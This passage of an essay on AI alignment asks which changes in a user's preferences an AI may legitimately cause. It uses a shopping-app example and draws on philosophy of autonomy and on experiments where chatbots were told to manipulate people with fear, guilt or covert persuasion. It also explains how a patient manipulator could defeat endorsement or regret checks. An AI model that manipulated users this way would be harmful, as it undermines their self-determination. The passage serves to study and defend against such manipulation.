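With a weight of one quarter, *X* only has to exceed 24, and with a weight of one twentieth, it has to exceed 88. For any weight above zero, some degree of enthusiasm is enough, and the later Ana will agree. Pettigrew allows a person to ignore a future self whose values are morally abhorrent, but enthusiasm for shopping isn't abhorrent.

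Without the weights, a before-and-after test is harder to cheat, but a patient manipulator could still pass by making many small changes. Ana might agree every month to a slightly more commercial feed and be content with each change afterwards, even though in January she would have rejected her December taste. To prevent this, the helper could let the January Ana judge the whole year. Armstrong similarly suggests in *Learning (meta-)preferences* that the AI should learn what a person wanted from data it could not influence, such as her behaviour over the past year. A manipulator who arrived in January would then fail, however thoroughly he changed her, but one who had arrived two years earlier would pass. Ana also could not outgrow her January preferences, even for good reasons.

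### A limit on later dissatisfaction

*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, turns endorsement into a formal constraint on what an AI may do. Let *τ* be the whole history of the interaction and *θ*_T the person's preferences at the end. The constraint is

D_refl(*τ*; *θ*_T) ≤ *ε*

where D_refl measures how dissatisfied she is with that history when she looks back. It is high if, by her final preferences, some readily available change would have made the history better. The tolerance *ε* sets how much dissatisfaction is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran leave the exact measure open and say that choosing one involves value judgements.

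A simple measure of Ana's dissatisfaction is the number of evenings on which she wishes she had chosen differently. Over ten evenings, with a tolerance of 2, the app violates the constraint if she buys on seven and still wants to save at the end, because her dissatisfaction is 7. If the app has turned her into a keen shopper by then, she regrets only the three evenings on which she saved, which still exceeds the tolerance. But if it converts her quickly enough to sell her something every evening, her dissatisfaction is 0 and the app satisfies the constraint. The constraint alone therefore gives the app an incentive to complete the manipulation. Felt regret may be useful evidence in general, but it can't reveal a manipulation that has removed it.

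Kanwal and Tran also require that errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences not be expected to grow, which would rule out false discounts. They further limit how far an AI may move the person's average expected preferences from a baseline, both at each moment and in total. Suppose 0 stands for Ana the saver and 1 for Ana the shopper, her baseline stays at 0, and the app moves her 0.1 toward 1 each evening. After six evenings, the distances add up to 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 0.6 = 2.1, so a total limit of 2 would stop the app there, even if she approved of everything it had done. Kanwal and Tran describe the limit at each moment as a limit on speed, but their formula measures her distance from the baseline, so it restricts slow changes as well.

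A thorough manipulator would therefore fail because of the baseline, not because of anything Ana endorses. This makes the choice of baseline very important. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for an educational system could be what a human tutor would do. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where a person's preferences already reflect some harm, such as addiction. Without intervention, Frankfurt's unwilling addict keeps his craving, so a treatment that ended the craving would take him far from the baseline, even though he would endorse the treatment wholeheartedly. Lifting the limit whenever the person approves would allow the treatment, but it would also allow the app to continue once it had led Ana to approve.

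## Does it matter how a preference came about?

A manipulator who changes what Ana wants can also change what she approves of wanting, and then neither her choices nor her reflections will reveal the manipulation. Some philosophers conclude that a preference can fail to be a person's own because of how it came about, even if nothing in her present state of mind would show its origin.

### The same mind by two routes

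The philosopher Alfred Mele's best-known case involves two academics. Ann works extremely hard because she has gradually come to care about her subject above everything else. Beth is equally talented but has other interests, and the dean wishes she worked harder. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes how the dean hires psychologists who learn what drives Beth, brainwash her into being highly motivated, and erase the values that were holding her back. Beth wakes up with Ann's values, thinks them over, approves of them and goes to work.

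Ann and Beth now have the same reward function and the same planner, so they have the same policy. They would also give the same answers if asked which of their desires they endorse. If Ann's devotion to work is her own and Beth's isn't, the difference must be in their pasts.

Frankfurt, whose test depends only on how a person's desires fit together now, denies that the origin of a desire affects responsibility. In a passage that Mele (2025) quotes in *Moral Responsibility*, he wrote that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Mele answers with the case of an exceptionally kind woman, who worked for years to become kind, but receives a ruthless killer's values overnight and acts on them the next morning. It is hard to hold her responsible in the way we would hold the killer.

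Mele cautiously concludes from such cases that a person is not responsible for an action if four things are true. For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing. She was responsible for having those values. Recent manipulation she did not consent to suddenly and radically changed them. And she now either cannot bring herself to act otherwise or could do so only because of other values the manipulators also implanted. Responsibility therefore requires the absence of this kind of history. Mele doesn't also require a good history, because he can't rule out a being who springs into existence with a complete set of values and is responsible for the first thing she does.

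His condition would not help Ana much, because her wish to save never ruled out wanting a parcel and the company took a year to change her. But the condition describes only one way responsibility can fail, so her not meeting it doesn't show that her new taste is her own.

Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, rejects the appeal to history. In another version of Mele's case, the manipulators turn Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that it would be reasonable to blame her if she then maliciously injured someone, because blame is a response to the ill will in what a person does, and Beth's ill will is real wherever it came from. This may be right about blame, but Ana's helper has to decide which preferences to promote, and someone can hold the new Beth responsible for her actions without wanting to help her get what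 she now wants.

Mele also has a test for values, which Weimer (2009) describes in *Beyond History*. A value is not authentically a person's own if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life and she is now practically unable to shed it. The test requires both conditions because everyday influences often bypass reflection. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* recounts Mele's example of Carl, who has promised himself not to snack for six months and in whom a manipulator induces a resistible urge to snack about once a day. Ana's notifications resemble these induced urges. If she could lose her taste for parcels by deleting the app for a few months, Mele's test would not rule out that the taste is her own.

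### Would she have resisted?

John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) begins by accepting that nobody is self-made. The task is then to say which of the many influences on a person are compatible with her governing herself. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's three conditions for a desire to be autonomous. In slightly simpler words:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
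2. Her lack of resistance does not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

In this test, the person judges the process that produced the preference rather than the preference itself. The old Beth would surely have resisted if she had known what the psychologists were doing, so her new preferences fail. Ana's taste for parcels also fails if she would have muted the app in the first week had she seen the company pick her weakest hour. The second condition prevents a manipulator from passing the test by making Ana too tired or frightened to object.

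Christman's later test asks whether a person would feel alienated from a trait after reflecting on how she came to have it. Alienation here means "feeling constrained by the trait and wanting decidedly to repudiate it" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Politics of Persons*). Weimer objects that her present state of mind determines her response. If the new Beth learns about the dean, she may resent the secrecy, but she will judge the result by the values the psychologists gave her and find it excellent.

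The original version avoids this problem if the old Beth is the judge. But she can then veto every change she would have resisted, and children resist many changes that they later have good reason to welcome. Both versions also require people to know themselves well. Christman acknowledges in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that accounts built on self-reflection appear to assume more of it than most people can achieve. A machine might help by showing Ana a record of when the notifications came and what she did next.

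### Nobody chooses all the causes

If Beth's values are suspect because other people produced them, everyone's values may be suspect. Philosophers have turned this worry into an argument about free will, which Cyr (2019) presents in three steps in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*. Beth is not responsible for what she does after the brainwashing. If the past and the laws of nature settle everything people do, she is not relevantly different from anyone else. In that case, nobody is ever responsible. Garnett (2015) asks why it should matter who or what pulls the strings if we are all marionettes anyway.

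One reply is that the psychologists tampered with a character that already existed. Cyr describes a case by Mele that removes this difference. A goddess called Diana creates a fertilised egg, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who thirty years later will do a particular thing she wants. Nobody tampers with Ernie, but many people still hesitate to hold him responsible. Another reply accepts that Beth is like everyone else and concludes that she is responsible.

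Ana's helper doesn't need to settle that dispute. The argument shows that a preference isn't suspect merely because it has outside causes, but neither Mele nor Christman claims otherwise. Ann's love of her subject also had outside causes, such as teachers and books, but she could weigh what they offered and reject it. The psychologists gave Beth no such opportunity. Whether or not Ernie is responsible for his actions, he has no erased values for a helper to restore.

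### The fox and the grapes

A preference can have a doubtful history even if nobody manipulated the person who holds it. In a fable by Aesop and La Fontaine, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and declares that they are sour. Jon Elster used the story in the title chapter of his 1983 book *Sour grapes* to criticise the idea that a just society is one that satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced that he can't have them. Elster calls a preference like the fox's, which has adjusted to what is available, an adaptive preference.

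Something similar could happen to Ana without an app. Suppose her rent rises until she can save nothing, and after some months she decides that saving is for dull people. She used to value a month's savings at 6 units and now values them at 1. A cheaper flat would let her save again, but with inconvenience that she counts as a loss of 3 units. Taking the flat was worthwhile by her old values but isn't by her new ones, so a helper who serves her present preferences will not mention it.

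Adjusting to circumstances is often sensible, though. Someone who can't afford to travel may deliberately take up walking near home and come to love it. Elster calls this character planning and thinks it doesn't threaten autonomy. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three explanations in Elster's work of how planning differs from adaptation, and rejects them all. Elster says that adaptation is purely causal, but planning has causes too. He says that adaptation is unconscious, but so is the way people usually come to want food or sleep. He also says that in planning, higher-order preferences shape lower-order ones. Colburn replies with the example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She hates washing the dishes but wishes she didn't, and this wish may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers independent women very little.

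Colburn argues that adaptation works only if its explanation stays hidden from the person. The fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that he believes it only because he can't reach them. The walker, however, can say "I took this up because I couldn't afford to travel" and go on walking. Colburn calls an influence covert if it has to stay hidden to work. This is stricter than the hidden-influence definition of manipulation, since some hidden influences would still work if the person knew about them.

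We can therefore learn something by telling a person why she has a preference. If the preference then disappears, it probably depended on her not knowing. We learn less if it survives, because she may have found other reasons for it. Colburn says this may happen to cinema-goers who learn that they want ice cream because of subliminal advertising. The new Beth could also give many reasons in favour of hard work.

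### Daniel, Elsa and Finley

The AI researcher Nora Ammann has applied these ideas to systems that influence people. Her sequence of posts, *The Value Change Problem*, argues that human values are malleable, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems can increasingly affect how values change. Legitimacy here concerns the process, much as a government's legitimacy depends on how it came to power rather than on whether its policies are good. Ammann focuses on the process because a change in values also changes the standard for judging the result.

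Her main examples are two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert, but suspects that his friend hears something valuable in the music that he is missing. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and eventually he loves jazz as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. They end up with the same taste, and nothing is wrong with it, but most people would object to what happened to Elsa.

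Ammann uses two criteria to tell such cases apart. The first is how far the person determined the process herself. Daniel acted on what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, one based on a value the person only partly grasps so far. The second is how far the person could still slow, stop or redirect the process. Daniel could have given up after any concert. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its methods then exploited her psychology and weakened her ability to leave.

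A third case shows that both marks come in degrees. A recommender keeps showing Finley videos about the joys of jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Finley had no idea beforehand that jazz was worth exploring, and the company's desire for revenue influenced which videos Finley saw. Such platforms can also encourage compulsive use. Still, nobody used anything like the cult's methods on Finley. Ammann thinks the case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and she offers self-determination as a starting point rather than a full account.

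Ana's case is fairly close to Finley's. She installed the app and can delete it, but she didn't set out to learn to enjoy parcels, and the company timed its notifications for when she was least likely to resist. If the app let her limit notifications to Saturday mornings and she left them on, there would be a stronger case for treating her new taste as legitimate.

### Changing people and keeping them the same

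*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop version of Ammann's argument from 2023, says that AI systems should neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent legitimate change. The first harm is the familiar one, in which a recommender alters the preferences it is supposed to predict. The second is easier to overlook because there is no visible change.

Ammann explains the second harm with the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. People often turn a value into an explicit measure, as schools do with grades. They then focus on what the measure captures and stop noticing what it leaves out, such as curiosity, so they lose the chance to correct it. An AI that screens job applications by a firm's existing criteria would make this worse. It would filter out unusual candidates more reliably than a human, who might have learned from one of them what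 the firm should be looking for.

The same could happen to Daniel. An assistant that knew he had slept through a concert would rank jazz near the bottom of its suggestions. If it never suggested jazz again, it would get no evidence that he could come to love it, and its estimate of his taste would keep looking accurate. This could happen without any plan to keep his preferences fixed, unlike the reward lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe.

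Ammann draws on an argument from John Stuart Mill to explain why this is a harm. People have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they have reason to protect their ability to change their minds. One critic objected that a person's ultimate values are the ones she does not want to change, and that what Ammann calls value change affects only her views about how to serve them. But the critic allowed that some ultimate values may be about how other values should change. If so, an assistant that hid jazz from Daniel could still be acting against what he ultimately values.

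### Legitimate reasoning as the target

Abram Demski, another AI researcher, extends the idea of legitimacy to reasoning in general. He proposes that alignment should aim for legitimate deliberation instead of learning people's values directly. He uses "legitimacy" to mean whatever makes reasoning worth trusting, and he chose the word to suggest both legitimate authority and logical validity.

Demski begins with a formal notion of endorsement. Let P₁ be Ana's probabilities and P₂ her accountant's. Ana endorses the accountant's opinion about some claim *x* if

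P₁(*x* | P₂(*x*) ∈ [*a*, *b*]) ∈ [*a*, *b*]

If she learned that the accountant's probability lay in a certain range, hers would move into that range. A person can endorse their own future opinions in the same way, and some theories of rationality say they always should. Demski thinks always doing so is unrealistic, because people forget things and get drunk.

An AI that fully endorsed its future beliefs, including those people will later train into it, would have the advantage of already acting on corrections it expected to receive. If it foresaw that people would teach it tomorrow that it should have shut down today, it would shut down today. But it would give the same weight to approval it had obtained through manipulation.

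Suppose there is a 60% chance that the shopping company will run a persuasive campaign. If it does, there is a 95% chance that by December Ana will say the purchases are good for her. If it doesn't, the chance is 20%. An assistant that adopts whatever Ana will say in December should already be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 65% confident that the purchases are good for her. An assistant that disregards what she would say after the campaign should be 20% confident. Demski wants an AI of the second kind, which trusts future feedback only to the extent that a legitimate process produced it.

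Demski's proposal is broader than Ammann's, applying to beliefs as well as values, and to the people training an AI as well as those using it. But it offers less guidance on particular cases, because he expects legitimacy to be as complicated as human values and wants people and AIs to work out its details together. This would be safe only if an AI with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy tended to improve that idea. Demski concedes that an AI which recognised most kinds of manipulation but missed a few could still cause a catastrophe.

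One commenter on his proposal pointed out that people hold conflicting ideas of legitimacy, and that following one idea could lead to results that supporters of another might not accept. The commenter suggested that people might still choose a method they were confident would reach a stable result, knowing that slightly different versions of it would reach different ones. Ammann's account faces a related objection. She looks at the process to avoid taking sides between old and new values, but deciding that self-determination matters is also a value judgement. A community that prizes tradition might think children should acquire their values through obedience, and doubt Daniel's way of exploring instead.

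I don't think either proposal escapes this objection.

Self-determination is another normative assumption that we cannot derive from observation, but it may be easier to agree on than most. People who disagree about whether Ana should shop can still agree that nobody should change what she wants while making it hard for her to prevent the change.

### Five difficult histories

The criteria give different answers about some ordinary ways in which people change.

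| History | Mele: did it bypass her control, and is she stuck with it? | Christman: would she have resisted? | Colburn: must the explanation stay hidden? | Ammann: could she steer or stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upbringing | At first there is little control to bypass | Often | Usually not | Barely at first, more with age |
| Education | Usually neither | Sometimes | No | Partly, if she can question and leave |
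| Sudden conversion | Perhaps bypassed, not always stuck | Perhaps | It depends on her reasons | Not the onset, perhaps what follows |
| Addiction she chose | Not bypassed, but stuck | No | No | Only in the early stages |
| Binding herself | Not bypassed, but stuck for a time | No | No | Not once it takes effect |

Upbringing is a hard case for all of them because a child can't consent to her first values. The philosopher Michael McKenna, whom Mele quotes, calls children's first values "dumb luck" and thinks how they got them has no bearing on their first responsible actions. Mele disagrees. If manipulators gave a kind little boy a rascal's values overnight, it would seem unfair to blame him for being unkind the next morning. The boy had already learned a little from the consequences of his actions, so he had some part in forming his old values. This suggests judging an upbringing partly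 by whether it makes a child better able to revise the values it gives her. A good school can pass the same test even if attendance is compulsory, and its teachers can explain their methods without making them less effective.

Religious conversion shows that suddenness is a poor guide to whether a preference is someone's own. Cyr quotes the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who calls some conversions "just as uninvited, and just as irrational" as Beth's. Yet a convert may go on to examine her faith for decades. Weimer uses Martin Luther to explain why the ability to respond to evidence matters in such cases. Luther reportedly said that he could do no other, and we don't usually conclude that his convictions were not his own. But suppose he had seen reliable evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the passages he relied on. If he had been unable to take it in, or to change his mind because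 of it, we might begin to doubt that he was in control of his convictions.

Some cults attack this ability directly. In *Unlearning Agency*, Metz describes a process that destroys a person's sense of self and her competence to act for herself. Several men in the Heaven's Gate cult volunteered for castration, in line with their beliefs. Their consent is weak evidence if the cult had damaged the capacity that makes consent meaningful.

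Addiction shows that a good history is not enough. Weimer takes from Mele the case of a specialist who, after careful thought, makes herself a heroin addict to study the experience. She later decides it is too dangerous but can't get rid of the craving. Weimer adds a second researcher, who has the willpower to quit but whose addiction prevents her from ever seriously considering it. He argues that neither researcher controls her desire any longer, because control requires being able both to recognise that a desire needs review and to act on the outcome of that review. Ammann's second mark covers both cases if being able to stop includes being able to think about stopping.

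### When both selves have a good claim

None of these criteria resolves the conflict that arises when someone wants to undo a limit they set for themselves. Suppose that in January Ana locks her shopping app for a year. In June, after a friend has taught her to sew and to notice how clothes are made, she asks her assistant to remove the lock so she can buy clothes. She chose the lock freely and came to her new interest freely, so the assistant can't decide which preference to serve by looking at how each came about.

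Ammann's emphasis on being able to stop favours the June Ana, but it would also make every firm commitment suspect. A commenter compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. Ammann acknowledged this and accepted that her criterion would sometimes rule out changes that people would have welcomed. A lock that opens after a week's notice might be a reasonable compromise, since it would block an evening's impulse but allow a lasting change of mind. Someone would still have to decide how long the notice period should be.

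Knowing that a preference has a bad history also doesn't settle what a helper should do next. If the psychologists restored Beth's old values against her present wishes, they would again be changing her overnight without her consent. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, considers people with dementia who lose their attachment to what used to matter to them, and asks whether others should still follow those values. Nobody manipulated these people, and they did not choose to change. Their old values have the better history, but the patients have to live with the care they receive now.

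### What a system would have to observe

Applying any of these criteria requires a record of the person's past as well as their policy, because two people with the same policy can have different pasts. Each criterion requires a different kind of record.

| Criterion | What a system would have to observe |
|---|---|
| Mele's test | How the value arrived, and whether she could lose it if she tried |
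| Christman's original test | What she wanted before the change, and how she would have reacted to seeing the process |
| Elster's adaptive preferences | Which options she had when her preference changed, and whether it changes back when they return |
| Colburn's covert influence | Whether the preference still rests on the same reasons once she knows its explanation |
| Ammann's legitimacy | Who started each step, and whether she could really have slowed, stopped or redirected it |
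| Demski's legitimacy | What produced each piece of feedback, including the system's own earlier actions |

Several entries concern what would have happened, which no record contains. If Ana never turned the notifications off, for example, the record doesn't show whether she could have. Even recorded facts may be unavailable. Her assistant can see when each message arrived, but only the company knows why it chose that hour, and it has little reason to say.

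## What evidence beyond choices can separate the explanations?

Ana's assistant can turn off the notifications and see what she does. No experiment can determine what she values without further assumptions, since by Armstrong and Mindermann's result even her complete policy is compatible with every reward function. But if the assistant makes some ordinary assumptions, such as that she isn't trying to ruin herself, the four explanations of her purchases predict different responses to the change.

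### Turning off the notifications

Suppose the assistant is considering two hypotheses. If a bias alone explains Ana's purchases, she will buy on 70% of evenings with or without notifications. If the notifications steer her, she will buy on 70% of evenings with them and 20% without. The assistant mutes the app for ten evenings, and she buys on three. The probability of exactly three purchases under each hypothesis is

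P(3 | bias) = 120 × 0.7³ × 0.3⁷ ≈ 0.009

P(3 | steering) = 120 × 0.2³ × 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.201

where 120 is the number of ways to spread three purchases over ten evenings. The result therefore favours steering by about 22 to 1. An assistant that had considered bias three times as likely beforehand should now favour steering by about 7 to 1.

With only ten evenings, a single purchase makes a large difference. If Ana had bought on four evenings, the evidence would have favoured steering by only 2.4 to 1, and if she had bought on five, it would have favoured bias by about 4 to 1. The test also does little to distinguish steering alone from a mixture of steering and bias. If Ana has a bias that the notifications make worse, so that she buys on 45% of quiet evenings, the probability of three purchases is 0.166, almost as high as under steering alone.

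The assistant should pick the quiet evenings by tossing a coin, because Ana may have little interest in shopping on the evenings the company leaves quiet. It would also help if Ana agreed to the test in advance without knowing which evenings it covered, because if she knew, she might save just to please the assistant.

Even a perfect version of this test shows only that the notifications affected Ana's purchases, which innocent messages can also do. Suppose the app truthfully tells her that the boots she has been waiting for are back in stock. Without the message she wouldn't know, so she would buy less, and the calculation would give the same 22 to 1. The assistant can learn more by changing the message than by removing it, such as by sending the same information at noon. If she still buys 70% of the time, the information probably matters more than the timing. If she buys 20% of the time,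 the timing matters, as expected if the app is exploiting her, although she may just be too busy to shop at noon.

If muting the app doesn't change her purchases, the assistant can doubt that the notifications are still causing them. Three explanations remain, and the assistant needs other evidence to choose among them.

| | Hidden value | Present bias | Exploitation | Preference change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
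| The notifications stop | She buys as before | She buys as before | She buys less | She buys as before, at least for a while |
| She learns how the company times them | She doesn't mind much | She may resolve to save, and still buy | She objects, and may buy less | She may object, but still enjoys buying |
| The assistant asks her repeatedly what she wants | Her answer depends on how candid she is | Saving in the morning, buying in the evening | Saving, except perhaps after a message | Saving last year, buying this year |
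| It asks the next day about a purchase | Little regret | Regret | Regret | Little regret |

These are tendencies rather than strict implications, and studies of real people show how unreliable some of them are.

### Experiments with random exposure

Researchers can rarely switch an influence on and off for one person over many evenings, so they usually assign different people at random to different conditions and compare the groups. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine such studies, run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about it, and answered again. They could then back their view with money, for example by giving up part of a bonus.

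About a third of them talked to a chatbot, Gemini 3 Pro, instructed to push one side using manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. Another third talked to the same model with the same kind of goal, but its instructions did not mention the tactics and told it not to deceive anyone. The rest, the comparison group, turned over cards with arguments that favoured one side, so they were also exposed to influence. In Ana's case, this would be like comparing the notifications with a one-sided leaflet instead of with no message at all.

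The comparison between the two chatbots is more useful. On public policy, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other. Both chatbots moved people more than the cards did on most measures, but neither did significantly better than the other. On finance, the chatbot told to manipulate did better on only one of four measures, but on health it got more people to switch sides than the other chatbot or the cards did.

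People can change their minds while talking with a manipulative system for reasons other than the manipulation. Some of the tactics may even have backfired. People were less likely to move toward the chatbot's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, but more likely to when it disparaged other people. These are correlations, and a chatbot may resort to guilt because someone is already resisting.

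Random assignment should give each group about the same mix of existing tastes and biases, so hidden value and bias are unlikely to explain a difference between groups on their own. It can't show whether the chatbot exploited a weakness, supplied a good argument or gave people a new preference. The participants also answered too soon afterwards to show whether any change would last.

An experiment can also compare hidden influence with open influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they split the voters into groups for eight more weeks. One group got a version that argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever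 the subject could come up naturally. The others kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, those effects would be equivalent to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. One reason for the smaller effect is that the covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of its group never encountered the subject, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. But the people it did reach moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, and those whose habits gave it more chances to raise the subject didn't move further.

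The result counts against using the size of an effect as a sign of manipulation. On the hidden-influence definition, the covert chatbot was the manipulative one, but it had only about a tenth of the open chatbot's effect. People in the open conversation could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they shifted anyway. We can't tell from the size of the shift whether they were responding to good arguments or to pressure.

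It also shows that a group experiment can detect effects too small for Ana's assistant to detect. Suppose muting the app would lower the share of evenings on which she buys from 70% to 69%. The assistant would need about 13,000 quiet evenings on average, or 36 years, to get evidence as strong as 22 to 1. The best evidence about a small influence on Ana may therefore come from other people, and its reliability depends on how closely she resembles them.

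How long an effect lasts could help identify preference change, since a new taste should outlast the influence that produced it. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had the chatbot present social media favourably. People's views moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) also reports that some effects of manipulative chatbot messages remained after a week, and that people recovered less after repeated exposure. These lasting effects make a purely momentary impulse less likely, but they don't establish a change in what people want, because a false belief can last just as long as a new taste.

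*When LLMs Manipulate* found that people's susceptibility varied with the wording, and that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. This complicates the bias explanation, because susceptibility may not be a fixed trait. If Ana resists a message about an expiring offer, her assistant can't conclude that she would also resist one that appears to come from an expert.

### Telling people about the influence

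Colburn's idea of covert influence suggests telling a person about an influence to see whether it still works, and Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, ran a similar test on beliefs. They had 488 people ask an AI agent for advice on subjects such as managing money, while the agent secretly tried to move them towards a harmful belief. After the agent's third reply, about half the participants received a warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged the agent's manipulative replies, and they could open a tag to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and its possible motive.

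On a scale from 0 to 100, people without the warnings moved 15.3 points towards the agent's goal, and people with them moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The warnings also lowered trust in the agent's intentions from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale. People's confidence in their final beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups, so being confident did not indicate that someone had resisted the influence.

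The hidden tactics may have caused most of the shift, but a frightening label might make people distrust an honest adviser too. Both groups talked to the same manipulative agent, so an experiment would also need a group with an honest adviser. Suppose that adviser also moved people by 15 points without warnings. If warnings cut that to 3, the drop would reflect general distrust. If they cut it only to 13, the much larger drop for the manipulative agent would be good evidence that its influence depended on concealment.

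Ana's assistant could show her a chart of when the notifications came and what she bought afterwards. If she loses interest in the purchases, hidden value and a settled new taste both become less plausible. If she keeps buying, both remain possible, but so does present bias, because knowing about an impulse doesn't remove it. Exploitation also remains possible. In the study by Smith and colleagues, people who received warnings simply went along with the conversation in about 40% of their messages and challenged the agent's motives in fewer than 5%, although both figures include messages they wrote before the first warning. The warnings also lowered their trust more than their willingness to act on the advice.

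Timing also matters. At the end of the study, the researchers told everybody what the agent had really been trying to do. People who had received no warnings then thought less of its advice, but still more of it than people who had seen the tags during the conversation. A chart that Ana sees after a year of notifications may therefore have less effect than one she sees in the first week, even if the company has exploited her all along.

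The assistant would also need to know which messages to flag. Smith and colleagues took their labels from the agent's own plan, which recorded the tactic it chose before writing each reply. They had first tried to label replies from the text alone, but two researchers who labelled 100 replies agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. Ana's assistant has no access to the company's plan, so it can tell her when each message was sent but can't reliably judge which ones to flag.

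### Asking the same question again

To show that Ana's preferences have changed, her assistant must first know how often people change their answers for no important reason. *Moral Change or Noise?* measured this by asking participants to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 choices. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout changed so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks.

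Participants changed their answer to the same pair of options about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved difficult trade-offs. The study did not try to persuade them of anything between the two answers. So if Ana says in January that she would rather save and in June that she would rather buy, that one reversal is weak evidence that somebody changed her preference. Suppose noise reverses her answer 15% of the time, while a real change of preference would reverse it 90% of the time. One reversal then favours a real change by 6 to 1. Three separate reversals in June would favour it by 216 to 1, but only if the occasions were independent, and a tiring month at work could affect all three.

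Repeating a question can rule out momentary noise, and asking it in both the morning and the evening can help identify present bias, but neither can show what caused a lasting change. Many participants in the study relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, or they may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts. An AI should learn from the change in the first case and ignore it in the second. The study concludes that choices alone, even over several sessions, cannot show which explanation is right, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

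Whatever the reason, these changes limit what a system can learn. AI models trained on individual people's choices had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable than for the most stable group. Most of these models also got worse over time. An assistant that learned Ana's tastes in January and predicted her choices poorly in June could wrongly attribute ordinary drift to the shopping app.

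### What people say and what they show

Ana's stated wish to save conflicts with what she does, so it would help to know whether people's statements or their choices are generally more reliable evidence. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two in an experiment with 267 people. Each person made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. One copy of the AI received the choices and another received the instructions. Both predicted how the person would choose between 13 new pairs of lotteries.

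The AI with the choices was right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI with the instructions and 65% for an AI that knew nothing about the person. Seeing two well-chosen decisions was enough to match the written instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions from the person's choices, the score rose to 73%, which suggests that people mainly have trouble putting their preferences into words. The choices had the greatest advantage over the instructions among people who often departed from the standard theory of rational choice, perhaps because complicated preferences are harder to describe.

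This adds a mundane explanation for Ana's behaviour. When she says she wants to save, she may mean everywhere except on a few things she loves, even if she has never said so. Some of the apparent conflict would then come from her imprecise wording, which makes this a milder version of the hidden-value explanation. Her assistant can test it by asking her about particular purchases.

The experiment can't show that choices are a better guide than words to what is good for someone, because Ellis and Huang scored each AI by how well it predicted further choices. For Ana, an AI that always predicts a purchase is right on 70% of evenings, while one that trusts her words and always predicts saving is right on 30%. The first AI has the same lead whether Ana secretly loves her parcels, has a present bias, responds to well-timed messages or has acquired a new taste. Ellis and Huang leave cases where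 words and choices conflict, such as present bias, to future research, and note that a person's true preferences may be unclear in such cases.

Designers can't avoid the question by giving an assistant both kinds of evidence. When the two led to different predictions, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time, so Ana might get different help depending on which company's model she used. She also can't easily choose the right one. Participants could choose which version of the AI would act for them. Among those for whom the choice made a difference, 56% picked the more accurate version, which is not significantly better than guessing.

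### Regret

If Ana wishes the next morning that she hadn't bought something, the purchase probably didn't serve her goals. Regret is attractive evidence because she is judging a particular choice after the temptation has passed. It counts against hidden value and a completed change of preference. It does little to distinguish present bias from exploitation, since she would regret giving in to an impulse whether or not someone else provoked it.

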